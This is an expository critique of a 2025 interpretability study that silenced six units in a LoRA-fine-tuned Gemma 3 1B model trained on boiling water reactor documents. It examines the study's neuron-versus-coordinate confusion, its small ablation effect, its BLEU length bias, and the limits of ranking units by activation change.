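# Does silencing the few neurons that changed most in fine-tuning reveal how a language model holds specialised knowledge?

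## Fine-tuning, neurons and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large, general body of writing. Those who want a model for medicine, law or engineering often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents from that subject. Researchers can then compare the base model, as it was before fine-tuning, with the adapted model.

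The adapted model usually answers questions on its subject better, but inspecting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, is not enough to show where the improvement lies. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, offers a test that takes little computation. Researchers run both models on the same questions, find the few internal units whose average activity differs most, switch those units off in the adapted model, and check whether its answers get worse. If they do, researchers infer that those units hold the new expertise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) applies this reasoning to a small model trained on documents about boiling water reactors.

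People in such fields have good reason to want the method to work. Lee writes that US quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic, and that the opacity of language models has largely limited AI in nuclear facilities to non-safety roles. Lee proposes, roughly, that if a few units held the reactor knowledge, an inspector could record their normal activity when approving the model and check for departures afterwards. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for studying medical models: trust in a sensitive field depends on knowing what the specialised training changed. An error would be serious in these fields, because an auditor with the wrong list of units would monitor the wrong part of the model.

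### Inside a transformer layer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

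The residual stream connects the blocks. It is a running vector at each position that every block reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. A block can therefore change the stream only by adding to it, though it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

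An MLP block first multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and then multiplies by another matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each entry in the long middle list belongs to one neuron, and the entry's value is that neuron's activation. Leaving out bias terms, the block's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $m$ is the number of neurons, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ (a number that depends on the input), and $v_i$ is the neuron's write vector, which is the same for every input. In the simplest design, $a_i(x)=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$, where $k_i$ is a vector of input weights and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, so a neuron becomes active when the input resembles its $k_i$. This reading comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which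 treats each $k_i$ as a key and each $v_i$ as the value stored under it.

The Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a gated version of the block, in which each activation is the product of two readings of the input, only one of which goes through the non-linear function. The output is still a sum of write vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) note in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* A gated activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and a neuron with a negative activation writes in the opposite direction to its write vector.

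Lee adapted the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The model has 26 layers, a residual stream 1,152 numbers wide, and 6,912 neurons in each layer's MLP block, which makes nearly 180,000 neurons in all (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*).

### Neurons and output coordinates

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network. They reserve it for the hidden layer of the MLP, the $a_i$ of the formula. An output coordinate is one entry of the vector that the whole block adds to the stream. Gemma 3 1B has six times as many neurons per block as output coordinates, and every coordinate combines contributions from all of the block's neurons. "Unit" can serve as the general word for whichever element a study selects.

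A toy block with three neurons and two output coordinates makes the difference concrete. Let the write vectors be (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 2), and let the activations on some input be 1, 3 and 2. The block then writes 1 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) + 2 × (−2, 2) = (1, 2). Silencing a unit means setting its activation to zero while the model runs, with the weights left alone; researchers also call this zero ablation. The effect depends on what sort of unit it is:

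| Intervention | Output of the block |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) |
| Silence neuron 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Silence neuron 2 | (−2, 5) |
| Silence neuron 3 | (5, −2) |
| Set output coordinate 1 to zero | (0, 2) |

Silencing any one neuron changes both coordinates. Zeroing a coordinate removes one part of what all three neurons write and leaves the other part in place, which silencing a single neuron cannot reproduce. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning by neuron and by coordinate can also give different results. Suppose fine-tuning raises the activation of neuron 1 from 1 to 3 and that of neuron 3 from 2 to 4. The output becomes (1, 8). The first coordinate is unchanged because two large changes cancel in it, so a researcher ranking coordinates by how much they changed would put it last.

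There is also a theoretical reason to treat coordinates with caution. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis: rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would give entirely different coordinates but leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons cannot be rotated in this way, because the non-linear function acts on them one at a time. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) accepts that some coordinates of trained models do stand out, contrary to the theory, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust the weights. A coordinate may well carry something special, then, but it is still not a neuron. The six "neurons" in the reactor study were probably output coordinates, because Lee's code zeroes entries in the output of the last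 MLP block and all six unit numbers lie below 1,152.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model. For a weight matrix $W$ it learns a change $\Delta W$ of the same size, which is expensive to train and to store when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the popular economy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *LoRA*, freeze $W$ and write the change as a product of two thin matrices:

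$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. The matrix $A$ maps the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to $d$ outputs. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. A constant $\alpha/r$ scales the update.

In one layer of Gemma 3 1B, the matrix that holds the write vectors has 6,912 × 1,152 entries, or about eight million. A rank-8 update, which Lee used, trains 8 × (6,912 + 1,152) = 64,512 numbers, less than one percent of that. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning. They adapted only the attention matrices, whereas Lee also adapted the MLP matrices. Training few numbers can still alter many neurons, because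 the product $BA$ generally changes every row and column of the matrix.

After LoRA training, developers can add $BA$ into $W$ and keep only the sum. The adapted model then has exactly the same shape as the base model. Neuron 4,000 of layer 12, for example, exists in both, so the method under test can subtract its activation in one model from its activation in the other. The two activations may still not be comparable. Chen and colleagues' method requires fine-tuning to preserve each neuron's input and write vectors, so they chose a training technique that only rescales activations. LoRA applied to the MLP matrices does not meet this condition exactly, though the vectors may move very little. Tanwar and colleagues found consistently high similarity between the weights of medical models and those of the models they came from.

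### Patching and circuits

Silencing replaces an activation with zero, while patching replaces it with the value the same unit takes in another run or another model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of patching as three runs: one on a normal prompt, one on a prompt altered to remove the information that matters, and one in which a chosen activation is copied from one of those runs into the other. Putting the altered value into the normal run tests whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour, and putting the normal value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

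Researchers can study fine-tuning by transferring activations between the models before and after it. Chen and colleagues copy activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training as it generates each token. Yang and colleagues set chosen neurons in a pre-trained model to the average values they have after the model is trained to avoid toxic language.

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that jointly carry out a behaviour. Makou and colleagues use a testable working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. A ranked list of neurons doesn't include these connections, so it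 doesn't by itself describe a circuit.

### The procedure under test

With these terms in place, the procedure comes down to four steps.

1. Run the base model and the adapted model on the same inputs and average each unit's activation over them. The activation change of unit $i$ is $\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\,\text{adapted}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{base}}$.
2. Rank the units by the size of $\Delta_i$, ignoring its sign, and keep the top few.
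3. Silence each of these units on its own in the adapted model, then silence all of them together.
4. Score every altered version on questions from the specialised subject and compare the scores with those of the intact adapted model and the base model.

Other researchers combine the same techniques differently. Chen and colleagues rank neurons by the root mean square of the difference in activation, which also catches a neuron whose activation rises on some tokens and falls on others. They then patch thousands of neurons and compare the result with random sets of the same size. Tanwar and colleagues silence neurons in medical models, but choose them by average activation rather than by how much that average changed. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses the whole average difference as a direction across all the units at one place in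 the network, and subtracts a scaled copy of it while the model generates its answer. For comparison, it also tests a random direction and the average direction from other subjects, both matched in size. The four-step version is the simplest of these methods and includes no such comparison.

### What a fall in the score could mean

Suppose the base model scores 40 on a test of reactor questions, the adapted model scores 60, and the adapted model with five units silenced scores 57. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions from these scores, some much stronger than others.

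A fall of three points, if it is larger than chance would produce, supports the modest conclusion that the adapted model does worse without these units. It does not yet show that the units are needed for reactor questions in particular, since silencing them might damage answers on any subject.

Testing the stronger claim, that the units account for most of what the model learned, requires the base model's score, because it shows how much fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning added 20 points and silencing the units removed 3, so only 15 percent of the gain disappeared. Statistical significance doesn't settle the claim, because with enough test questions a very small fall can be significant. Losing nearly all of the gain would be much better evidence. Copying the units' adapted activations into the base model and measuring how much of the 20-point gain appears would be a better test still.

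Both necessity and sufficiency can be tested. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied the neurons that three Llama models use for arithmetic. To test necessity, they knocked out the chosen neurons. To test sufficiency, they kept only those neurons in the later MLP blocks and replaced all the others there with their average activations. They left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so "sufficient" here means sufficient when the rest of the model is largely intact.

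The most ambitious conclusion is that the units reveal the mechanism, meaning how the model gets from a question about a pump to a correct answer. Lee draws this conclusion, writing of tracing domain expertise to "verifiable neural circuits". Even if silencing the units removed 100 percent of the gain, that would not establish the mechanism. Silencing every neuron in the network would probably remove the whole gain too, without showing how the model had produced its answers. An account of the mechanism has to specify which inputs activate each unit, what the unit writes to the residual stream, and which later components use it. Traceability rules would call for such an account, since an engineer who must justify a recommendation needs the steps that led to it, and a list of units whose removal lowers the score does not supply them.

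## The reactor study: six silenced units and what they changed

Lee, of Hanyang University's nuclear engineering department, applied the four-step procedure to a model trained on documents about boiling water reactors. Silencing six units together lowered the model's score by a statistically significant amount, but about 91 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning remained. Much of that improvement may have been a change in how the model phrased its answers.

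### How Lee trained and tested the model

The source texts were an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency report on severe accidents, an International Atomic Energy Agency manual for a reactor simulator, and system descriptions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training centre. A script cut them into chunks and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to write questions and answers based only on each chunk. This produced 1,304 pairs. Lee used 80 percent of them (about 1,043) for training and the other 20 percent (about 261) for evaluation. Both sets included questions from every source document.

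Lee then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B using LoRA at rank 8 on both the attention and the MLP matrices. Based on the sizes of those matrices, this gives about 6.5 million trainable parameters across the 26 layers, less than one percent of the model. Training was also short. Two passes through the data in batches of eight come to about 260 weight updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value during the first 50.

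Lee ranked the units of the final MLP layer by how much their activation changed over the whole evaluation set and kept the top six. Average activation rose after fine-tuning in five units (#1086, #560, #1066, #176 and #890) and fell in #941. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Lee gave no reason for stopping at six or for looking only at the final layer, but a revision included reasons for both. Lee justified the number six by an elbow rule, which sorts the units by the size of their change and stops where the curve flattens, though that point may not mark a real boundary.

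Lee scored every version of the model with BLEU, a measure from 2002 designed for machine translation. It runs from 0 to 1 and counts how many of the words and short word sequences in an answer also occur in a reference answer, here GPT-4o's.

### Nine percent of the gain

Fine-tuning raised the average BLEU score from 0.027 to 0.150, a gain of 0.123. The table sets each reported score against that gain.

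| Model | BLEU | Loss from the adapted model | Share of the gain lost | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.027 | 0.123 | 100% | Yes |
| Adapted | 0.150 | – | – | – |
| #1066 silenced | 0.147 | 0.003 | 2% | Yes |
| #890 silenced | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0% | No |
| #560 silenced | 0.152 | −0.002 | −2% | No |
| All six silenced | 0.139 | 0.011 | 9% | Yes |

For the group of six, the calculation is

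$$\frac{0.150-0.139}{0.150-0.027}=\frac{0.011}{0.123}\approx 0.09$$

The published scores have only three decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 10 percent. Lee does not report this ratio, but it changes how the result looks, because a model with all six "key neurons" switched off still scores 0.139, more than five times the base model's score.

The significance tests are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which suit paired data. The test takes the difference between two models' scores on each question, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive and negative ranks balance. Silencing all six units lowered scores significantly (p < 0.05), as did silencing #1066 or #1086 alone. Silencing any one of the other four did not have a significant effect.

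Lee infers a distributed circuit with hubs from this pattern. Lee argues that if each unit were an independent expert, silencing any one of them should do visible harm. Silencing most of the units individually did no harm that the test could detect, but silencing the group did, so Lee concludes that the expertise must belong to the units acting together. Lee calls the two units that mattered on their own "hub neurons" within the circuit. In the first version, Lee describes the results as "compelling evidence for a circuit-based hypothesis", but softens this in the revision to evidence consistent with such a hypothesis.

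The data fit a simpler account equally well: the six units might each make a small separate contribution, most of them too small for a test on 261 questions to detect. A non-significant result does not show that an effect is zero, and several undetectable effects can add up to a detectable one without any interaction between the units. Lee does not test whether silencing all six units together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from silencing each one alone.

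### Roles drawn from single answers

Lee also gives each unit a job, based on reading answers that the model produced with that unit silenced:

- **#1066 and #1086, key concepts.** With #1066 silenced, an answer about Swedish updates to severe accident guidelines lost the name "Swedish Defence Equipment (SDEk)" and referred only to a new version of the system.
- **#941, suppressor of general language.** The base model opened one answer with chatty praise for the question and expanded BWR as "Bushel-Wall Reactor". Lee suggests that fine-tuning turned this unit down to prevent such lapses.
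- **#176, procedural logic.** With this unit silenced, the model gave a nonsensical answer about when operators should move from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines.
- **#560, over-simplification.** The intact model wrote that maintaining the water level lets jet pumps work "effectively and efficiently". With #560 silenced, the answer mentioned preventing damage to the pump.
- **#890, redundant or specialised.** Silencing it had no observable effect on any answer.

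Lee presents these as hypotheses, and the support for each is thin. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a small disturbance that changes one word can change the rest of the answer. Among 261 answers, a few will usually change strikingly whichever unit is silenced. To show that #176 handles if-then logic, Lee would need to compare many procedural questions with many non-procedural ones and find that silencing the unit harms answers to the procedural ones more. The average scores don't provide such evidence, because silencing #176 or #560 had no significant effect on them.

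The roles proposed for #941 and #890 have problems of their own. The evidence for #941 comes from the base model's answers, but that model differs from the adapted one in every layer, so its answers can't be used to tell what this one unit does. Lee suggests that #890 may matter only in some narrow context missing from the evaluation data, but Lee chose the unit because its average activation changed so much on those same data. A simpler possibility is that its activation changed without affecting which words the model produced.

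The detail lost when #1066 was silenced may also not have been correct. A defence-equipment body would be an odd source of guidance on reactor accidents, and the model may have made up the name. Lee counts it as part of the "factual terminological backbone" of an expert answer but does not report checking it against the source document.

The examples for the group of six are more dramatic. Asked about a station blackout, the adapted model explained that all AC power is lost and that two steam-driven systems then maintain the water level, with batteries to control them. With the six units silenced, it answered, "A station blackout is a loss of power. The reactor will shut down." Lee gives three such pairs, in which silencing cut the answers from 42, 47 and 42 words to 16, 13 and 7. But the intact answers in these pairs are about twice as long as the adapted model's average of 22.9 words over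 the whole evaluation set, and Lee reports that silencing did not substantially change that average. The pairs illustrate the worst cases, and a reader who took them as typical would greatly overestimate the effect of silencing.

### What the hook zeroed

Lee's description of the silencing step supports the suspicion that the six "neurons" are output coordinates. A hook, which is code that intercepts a module's result while the model runs, sets chosen entries of the final MLP layer's output to zero. In the Gemma 3 source code of vLLM, a program for running language models, that output is a vector that already combines the neurons' contributions. To silence a neuron, the hook would have to intervene one step earlier, before the layer's last multiplication.

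The unit numbers point the same way. The model's configuration file, in a copy at Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, confirms the two widths, 6,912 for the hidden layer and 1,152 for the residual stream, and the highest of the six numbers is 1,086. If Lee had been ranking hidden neurons, there would be no reason for the winners to cluster at the start of the list, and the chance that six random picks would all fall in the first sixth of it is

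$$\left(\frac{1152}{6912}\right)^6=\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^6=\frac{1}{46{,}656}$$

Given the hook's position and the numbers, the study's "neurons" are very likely output coordinates. An inspector who read the list literally and monitored hidden neuron 1,066 would be watching an unrelated unit.

The mistake also affects what the intervention does. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplying each entry by a learned weight. Zeroing an entry that held a fraction $f$ of the vector's total squared size lowers the root mean square, so the other entries grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-f}$. An entry with one percent of the total would hardly matter, but one with 20 percent would enlarge the other 1,151 entries by about 12 percent. Lee reports changes in average activation, from which this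 fraction cannot be calculated, so the side effect could be negligible or could account for a good part of the 0.011.

It also matters that the layer is the last one. Lee writes that the hook zeroes the values before they reach subsequent layers, but no layers follow. Only another normalisation and the matrix that turns the vector into scores for the model's 262,144 possible tokens come after the final MLP block. An output coordinate there raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. It can influence the choice of the next word, and through that word the rest of the answer, but no later layer can use it as a step in reasoning about a procedure. If the model does work out when to change from one set of guidelines to another, it must do most of that work in earlier layers.

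The study also doesn't show that the final layer is a good place to look. The LoRA settings cover both attention and MLP blocks, and the usual software applies such settings to every layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 × 1,152 = 29,952 output coordinates in its MLP blocks, and Lee compared only the 1,152 in the final layer. The six largest changes there may not be among the largest in the model, or among the most important.

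### Selection, comparison and significance

Lee chose the units on the evaluation set and then measured the effect of silencing them on the same questions. This is less serious than it may sound, because Lee chose the units by their activations and not by how much silencing them hurt performance. Still, a unit's average change depends on the questions used, and the study does not show that another sample of reactor questions would yield the same six. Selecting on the training questions and testing on the evaluation questions would have settled this with almost no extra work.

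The missing comparison with random units is more serious. Without it, we can't tell whether the loss of 0.011 comes from these six coordinates in particular or from zeroing any six coordinates in the last layer. If zeroing random sets of six caused an average loss of 0.010, the selection rule would have found almost nothing special, and the 9 percent would mostly reflect general damage. The 9 percent would look much more like a real, if small, effect of the chosen units if random sets caused no loss. Testing a hundred random sets would require about 26,000 short answers, which takes little compute for a model of this size. Restoring the values the units had in the base model would be closer to undoing the fine-tuning than zeroing them is.

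Lee also applies the same threshold of 0.05 to every test. Seven of the tests involved silencing, six for single units and one for the group. If silencing had no real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. This figure is only a guide, because the tests share the same questions and adapted model and so are not independent. Three significant results out of seven are more than chance would usually produce. But the usual correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to 0.05/7, about 0.007, and Lee reports the p-values only as bars in a chart and as above or below 0.05. The group effect may well survive correction. The hubs' status is less secure because it rests on very small differences, such as the 0.003 for #1066.

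A high score could also reflect remembered sentences, because of how Lee split the data. A script generated several questions from each chunk of text, and the split put questions from every document into both the training and evaluation sets. A question in the evaluation set may therefore closely resemble one in the training set. Remembering a sentence is a kind of knowledge, but a weaker kind than the ability to answer new questions about a reactor.

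### Shorter answers and higher BLEU

All of this takes the gain of 0.123 as a measure of expertise, and that assumption is doubtful. The base model's answers averaged 71.4 words and the adapted model's 22.9. BLEU rewards such a change directly, as its definition shows:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the fraction of the answer's words that match the reference, $p_2$ is the same fraction for pairs of adjacent words, and so on up to sequences of four. If an answer repeats a word more often than the reference does, the extra repeats don't count as matches. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of an answer shorter than the reference and equals 1 for a longer one.

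If a reference answer has 20 words, a 71-word answer can match at most 20 words, so its word precision cannot exceed 20/71, or 0.28. A 23-word answer can reach 20/23, or 0.87. If both answers contain the reference sentence word for word and the rest is padding that matches nothing, the longer answer's precisions for sequences of one to four words are 20/71, 19/70, 18/69 and 17/68, which give a BLEU score of 0.27. The shorter answer scores 0.86. Deleting 48 words of padding therefore triples the score, although both answers state the same fact in the same words.

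The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much of Lee's gain could come from length alone. If the base model's answers shrank from 71.4 words to 22.9 by losing only words and sequences that matched nothing, the four precisions would rise by factors of between 3.1 and 3.4, and BLEU would go from 0.027 to about 0.088. That would be half of the reported gain, without the model learning anything about reactors. The estimate is crude, because it uses average lengths and because real cuts would also remove some matching words. It also leaves out every other effect of style, which could raise the score further. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the reference answers, so a model that picks up its phrasing will match more sequences even where it knows no more than before.

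BLEU is also a poor measure of whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference is "The reactor core isolation cooling system does not need AC power". A model that writes the same sentence without "not" is wrong but scores 0.71. Another model writes, "It runs on steam from the reactor, so losing AC power doesn't stop it." That answer is right, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it scores zero on unmodified BLEU.

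Lee acknowledges that BLEU "does not verify factual accuracy" and calls for measures that check answers against a trusted source. Lee defends BLEU because precise and fluent wording matters in a control room, where an ambiguous answer can lead to an operating error. That is a fair reason to measure wording, but it can't support Lee's further interpretation that shorter answers and higher BLEU show the model has learned to put factual precision before verbosity. A model that had learned only to be brief would produce the same two trends.

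Silencing all six units left the answers about as short as before, so length cannot explain the loss of 0.011. The most visible effect of the fine-tuning was that the model learned to answer briefly, and it does not need these units to do so.

### Does light fine-tuning teach facts?

A long-running debate about fine-tuning affects how to interpret the other half of the gain. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, from 2023, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, while later training on example answers teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the supporting evidence: about a thousand examples can be enough to make a model follow instructions well, and fine-tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens. Lee's training set is about that size, with just over a thousand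 examples.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) says that supporters of the hypothesis have never clearly defined "knowledge" and "capabilities", so they argue for it on quite different grounds. Some cite how few examples a model needs, and others how few weights have to change. Other researchers object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had the ability all along.

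In a close parallel to the reactor study, *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on 270 worked exercises from a university control systems course. Every reference answer in the data had the same three headings: Solution, Method and Teaching Points. The models were tested on 54 unseen exercises at LoRA ranks of 4, 8 and 16. ROUGE-L, which like BLEU measures overlap with a reference answer, rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

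The change in format was far larger. The smaller base model never used the Solution heading and used the Method heading in 13 percent of its answers. After training at rank 8 or 16, it used both in every answer. The larger model used them in 9 and 17 percent of its answers respectively before training, and in every answer after training at any of the three ranks. Lu and colleagues conclude that the improvement "concerns form and style" and should not be equated with better reasoning about the subject. Their experiment leaves this open, because nobody graded the answers for correctness and the models may also have learned some control theory. Lee also reports overlap scores, and this experiment shows that a light LoRA fine-tune can reliably raise such scores, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, when the only verified change is in presentation.

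However, there is good evidence that LoRA can store new facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee (a different Lee) and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on invented names and telephone numbers, which no model could have seen before, and on false statements that contradicted what the model had already learned. The adapters learned both. Their capacity was limited and grew with rank. At a fixed rank, performance fell as the researchers added more items, and lower-rank adapters failed first.

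The format of the training data made a large difference to how well models answered questions about 15 recent research papers. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 3.19 from an automated judge after training on the papers' raw text, and 5.89 after training on question-answer pairs written from them. A Qwen model of the same size scored 4.59 and 5.41. The reactor study also used question-answer pairs, so its model could have learned real facts.

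Lee's rank-8 adapter probably did not absorb all of its training data in two passes. If the training answers were about as long as the adapted model's own, 1,043 of them would contain about 24,000 words. When Back and colleagues measured how capacity depends on rank, they tested 1,000 to 20,000 tokens on models eight times the size of Lee's. In a separate test, a single large adapter saturated on a telephone directory of 64,000 tokens. The comparison is loose, because reactor documents are more repetitive than a telephone directory and a general model already contains part of their information.

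A model's knowledge of a fact is often partial, as *Autolearn* (2026) illustrates. After three passes of question-answer training, the facts that improved most were ones the model had already got right some of the time, two of which reached hit rates of 80 and 86 percent. Facts on which it had scored near zero ended up between 6 and 54 percent, and some of its earlier knowledge got worse. Much of Lee's source material is public, and Gemma's original training may well have included parts of it or similar texts. If so, some of the gain could come from more reliable recall of what the model had already partly learned.

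If fine-tuning mainly makes existing knowledge easier to express, the facts may sit in weights that hardly changed, and comparing activations before and after would miss the units that hold them. *A Layer-wise Analysis* reports a similar view from earlier research, that fine-tuning adjusts how confidently a model responds and leaves the places where it stores facts unchanged. The units that changed most would then be more likely to control brevity, tone or how readily the model uses technical terms.

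A better test would have to separate these possibilities before anyone silences a unit. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) offers a usable scheme. It tests each fact through recall, paraphrase, application to a situation, composition with something else the model has learned, and, where the fact contradicts the model's earlier learning, a counterfactual question. One invented fact is that a substance called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. When asked about a Zorvathine container full of liquid nitrogen, a model that just repeats this fact gets credit under lenient grading but not under strict grading, which requires it to conclude that the container would melt. The scheme also scores the original model without the fact in the prompt, to show what it could do before training, and with the fact in the prompt, to show what it can do when given the fact.

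For the reactor model, a recall question might ask which signals start the automatic depressurisation system. An application question would describe a plant with low water level and high drywell pressure, and ask which system should start by itself. A composition question would ask which pumps can inject water once the pressure has fallen. Lee could grade the answers for correctness, whatever their wording, and also test the base model with an instruction to reply in one short sentence. Lu and colleagues list the lack of a strong prompt for comparison as a limit of their own study. If the instructed base model scored close to the adapted one on BLEU, most of the 0.123 would reflect style. If the adapted model answered more of the application and composition questions correctly, it would have learned something about reactors, and silencing units could then show whether that knowledge depends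 on them.

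## What a change in average activation measures and misses

Lee's rule ranks units by how much their average activation changed during fine-tuning, but an auditor wants to know how much each unit's change altered the model's answers. A short derivation relates the two quantities and shows what the rule leaves out.

### From activation change to output change

Take one input, and let $y$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. In the base model, an MLP block writes $\sum_i a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. In the adapted model it writes $\sum_i a_i' v_i'$, where primes mark the values after fine-tuning. The difference between the two is exactly

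$$\Delta m=\sum_i \Delta a_i\,v_i+\sum_i a_i'\,\Delta v_i$$

The first sum covers neurons that became more or less active, and the second covers neurons whose write vectors changed.

The rest of the model converts $\Delta m$ into a change in $y$. For small changes, the gradient $g$ gives a good approximation. It is a list with one entry per output coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which $y$ rises as that coordinate rises. Multiplying through gives

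$$\Delta y\approx\sum_i \Delta a_i\,s_i+\sum_i a_i'\,(g\cdot\Delta v_i)+R,\qquad s_i=g\cdot v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the sensitivity of the output to neuron $i$, and $R$ contains the effects of everything that fine-tuning changed outside this block. The product $\Delta a_i s_i$ is the neuron's attribution. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual way to compute such products, which is to compare two prompts in one model using two forward passes and one backward pass. The same calculation works for one prompt in two models.

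Lee's six units are very likely output coordinates. The formula for these is shorter because the change in a coordinate already includes any change in the write vectors: $\Delta y\approx\sum_j \Delta m_j\,g_j+R$. For either kind of unit, Lee's rule uses only the change and ignores the sensitivity.

That would do little harm if all units had about the same sensitivity, but there is no reason to expect they do. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove that a direction with a strong average effect on the output may account for almost none of the variation in a model's activations, or for almost all of it. Their result concerns variation between inputs, but the same reasoning applies to differences between models. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that on a given input the models it studied operate in extremely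 low-dimensional subspaces, so a change in most other directions would barely affect the next token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, decided against using random directions as a control because replacing activations along one might do almost nothing.

### An example with four units

Suppose a block has four neurons with these values on some input:

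| Neuron | Base activation | Adapted activation | Change | Sensitivity | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 14.0 | +4.0 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.00 | +0.80 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.10, then 0.30 | +0.60 |

Neuron D is exactly as active as before, but fine-tuning changed its write vector, which raised its sensitivity by 0.20. Its effect is therefore 3.0 × 0.20 = 0.60. The four effects add up to 1.14, which makes the correct token about three times as likely.

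The neurons rank A, B, C, D by size of change but C, D, B, A by size of effect, so the neuron that changed most ranks last by effect. A researcher who kept the top two by activation change would study A and B, whose combined effect is −0.26. Restoring both to their base activations would improve the adapted model, even though fine-tuning as a whole helped it.

### Large changes that mean little

Activations have no natural unit. In a gated block, one could multiply by ten the input weights of a neuron that bypass the non-linear function, and divide its write vector by ten. The neuron's activation and its activation change would then be ten times as large, which would move it up the ranking, but the block's output would be the same on every input. The neuron's attribution would also stay the same, because its sensitivity would fall by the same factor of ten.

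Ostrow and colleagues note that a few activations in transformers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If fine-tuning moves a unit from 200 to 204, a shift of 2 percent, that unit outranks one that doubles from 0.5 to 1. In the reactor study, Gemma 3 also multiplies each output coordinate by a learned weight after Lee's hook, so a large change in a coordinate with a small weight barely reaches the residual stream. Dividing each change by the unit's normal spread across inputs would correct for scale, but it could also promote units that vary little and have little effect.

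A unit may also change only because its input did. For a simple neuron with input weights $k_i$, the number that enters the non-linear function changes by

$$k_i'\cdot x'-k_i\cdot x=k_i\cdot\Delta x+\Delta k_i\cdot x'$$

A neuron's average activation can change because earlier layers send it different input or because fine-tuning changed its own weights. Lee's adapter probably changed every layer, so the changes in the first 25 layers would already have altered the final layer's input. Silencing a neuron whose activation changed only because of its input may still lower the score, since the neuron may pass on something useful, but that wouldn't show that fine-tuning stored the knowledge there. Running the base model's final block on the input that reaches the adapted model's final block would directly measure the part of the change that comes from earlier layers.

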